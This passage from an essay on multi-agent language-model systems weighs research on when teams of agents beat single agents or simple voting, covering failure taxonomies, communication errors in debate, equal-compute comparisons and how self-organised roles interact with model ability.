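where *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The benefit reaches zero when *P* is about 0.17, which corresponds to 45%. However, the 0.040 is itself very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true turning point could be well above or below 45%. The table has exceptions too. The command-line tasks were below the threshold but gained almost nothing from teams, while the office tasks were well above it and gained a little. The general tendency is easier to believe than the exact number, since an agent that is usually right has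 less to gain from help.

### How teams fail

A team that works badly can fail even at a suitable task. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of work by seven popular systems, whose failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. They first studied 150 records closely to develop a list of 14 kinds of failure. About 44% of the failures they then found came from the design of the system or its instructions, 32% from agents working at cross purposes, and 24% from poor checking of the result.

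Cemri and colleagues improved performance by up to 15.6% by redesigning a team while keeping the same model, which is useful evidence about the effect of organisation. But the new teams presumably still failed most of the tasks that the original teams had failed. Some failures also depend on both the organisation and the model. For example, an agent may carry on when it should have asked another agent to clarify an instruction. A designer can add a rule that tells it to ask, but the agent still has to recognise when it doesn't understand.

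The list doesn't cover every kind of failure. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) examined failures that software developers had reported on GitHub, and judged that 39 of a random sample of 50 did not fit any of the 14 kinds. The percentages above therefore describe failures in seven particular systems, not in such systems generally.

Conversation can also create errors. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,211 failed discussions in subjects including medicine, finance and programming. Many of the failures appeared only after the agents had seen each other's answers. Some groups agreed too early or ignored a member who was right. Galbraith thought that firms combine scattered knowledge by getting experts to talk, but talking can also spread a mistake to experts who would have avoided it alone.

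A simple model shows when this will happen. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, supposes that in each round of discussion a wrong agent becomes right with probability *g*, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *h*. Discussion then lowers the agents' average accuracy if they start above

*g* / (*g* + *h*)

If a discussion corrects 20% of the wrong agents and misleads 10% of the right ones, the threshold is 0.2/0.3, or about 67%. A group that begins at 80% accuracy will get worse, because it has four times as many right agents to mislead as wrong ones to correct. This could help explain why Kim and colleagues found that teams were less useful when single agents already did well. The model assumes that the two rates, *g* and *h*, stay the same however many colleagues are right, which is unlikely in a real discussion.

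### Teams against equal computing

A team usually calls the model more often than a single agent does, so it can do better just by having more attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined nine published studies to see how often this matters. The studies contained 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer from one model and which also reported the model's results with several independent answers, usually combined by a vote. In 53 of the 123, the team did no better than the independent answers.

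One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, compared debate with voting across 14 pairings of a model and a test. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a vote among five separate answers, without any discussion, was right 74.7% of the time. Debate between five agents started from the same five answers and used more computing, but reached only 71.5%.

Counting agents therefore isn't enough to make a comparison fair. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, and each reads the others' latest answers, the debate costs as many tokens as

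*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

separate answers, where *r* is the share of a single attempt's tokens that make up the answer rather than the question. Five agents that debate for two rounds, with *r* equal to one half, use as much as 20 separate answers. A fair test would give the voters 20 answers too.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that if every agent receives the same information, discussion can't add any information about the right answer, though it can help the agents make better use of what they have. Hayek's traders have different information, since the shipper knows about a half-empty steamer and the canner doesn't. But when Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence for a question among several agents, their debate did worse than choosing at random from the four possible answers. Having different information wasn't enough, because the agents still had to mention the right facts,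 believe each other and put the facts together.

There is also reason to expect a single agent to do better than a team that uses the same number of tokens. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, point out that an agent that passes on a summary can lose information but can't add any. They tested three families of models on questions that require several linked facts, giving single agents and teams equal numbers of tokens for thinking. The single agents matched or beat the teams. Tran and Kiela's argument depends, however, on the assumption that one agent can make perfect use of all the text it is given. They expect teams to become competitive when it can't, for example because the text is too long or confusing.

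*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) treats this as a trade-off. Dividing a task gives each agent a fresh start with less to read, but information may be lost at each handoff. The paper also describes a competing proof that a team's relative advantage grows without limit as a task requires more sequential steps. That seems to conflict with the Minecraft results, where long chains of dependent steps hurt teams. Both can be true if the proof's assumptions about handoffs don't hold in Minecraft, where keeping track of the whole plan was a large part of the job.

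Repeated attempts by the same model share some errors, which is the problem that weakened Condorcet's theorem. Suppose the model is wrong on 30% of single attempts, and half of those errors are ones that every copy makes. However many copies vote, they will still be wrong about 15% of the time. Voting is worth using only if a single agent with unlimited time to reason would be wrong more often than that. Agents with different prompts but the same weights may share mistakes in the same way.

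### Changing the agents and the organisation separately

An experiment has to vary both organisation and ability to show how they interact. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, did this with eight models and eight ways of coordinating them. In one arrangement, a coordinator assigned every role. In another, agents worked in a fixed order, saw what earlier agents had finished, and chose their own roles. In a third, all the agents chose roles at once, with only a record of roles in earlier tasks to guide them. Another language model scored the work on a scale from 0.25 to 1.

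With the same model in every agent, teams scored 0.724 when agents worked in order, 0.640 with a coordinator, and 0.503 when agents chose simultaneously. Agents that chose simultaneously often took the same role as another agent. So a small change in what agents saw and when had a large effect on the score of a team with identical components. Adding more agents had much less effect. Teams of 256 did no better than teams of 64 on simple tasks, and about 45% of the agents in the largest teams chose to do nothing.

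The comparison most relevant to the factor-isolation objection gave two models either fixed roles or a free choice:

| | Fixed roles | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.574 | 0.594 |
| GLM-5 | 0.574 | 0.519 |

Freedom to organise themselves raised Claude's score by 0.020 and lowered GLM-5's by 0.055, an interaction of 0.075. Someone who had tested only Claude would have wrongly predicted that GLM-5 would improve too. Dochkina concludes that only models above a certain level of ability benefit from organising themselves.

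That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. GLM-5 also did better when its agents chose their own roles in a fixed order than when a coordinator assigned the roles (0.800 against 0.713), so it could use some kinds of freedom. The scores are also an odd measure of ability, since in a separate part of the experiment GPT-4.1-mini, a small and older model, scored 0.971 and Claude scored 0.689. All the tasks were artificial, and no person checked the scoring. The experiment is still a good example of the right design.

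Other results confirm that the best organisation depends on the model used as the component. *WybeCoder* (2026) tested models on writing programs and proving them correct. Dividing the work into smaller goals for several agents helped Gemini 3 considerably, but GPT-5 and two Claude models did better when agents kept working on the whole problem.

The finance results from Kim and colleagues show why it's hard to extrapolate even when a team helps every model. With a coordinator, OpenAI's models rose from 46.5% to 79%, Anthropic's from 28.0% to 63.6%, and Google's from 28.0% to 74.0%. Anthropic's models gained nearly twice as much as OpenAI's in relative terms (127.5% against 69.9%), but almost the same in percentage points (35.6 against 32.5). Google's models started level with Anthropic's but gained 46 points. No fixed increase or fixed multiplier fits all three, so neither would be a safe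 way to estimate the missing result for much simpler parts.

All these models can read instructions, explain their work and revise it, so even the weakest is far closer to a person than to one of Holland's rules. If Dochkina is right that less capable agents need more fixed roles, anyone building with simpler components will have to supply more of the organisation in advance, as Minsky did when he decided that Add would always call Find. That would count against the hope that a market can organise simple parts by itself, though two models are too few to establish the trend.
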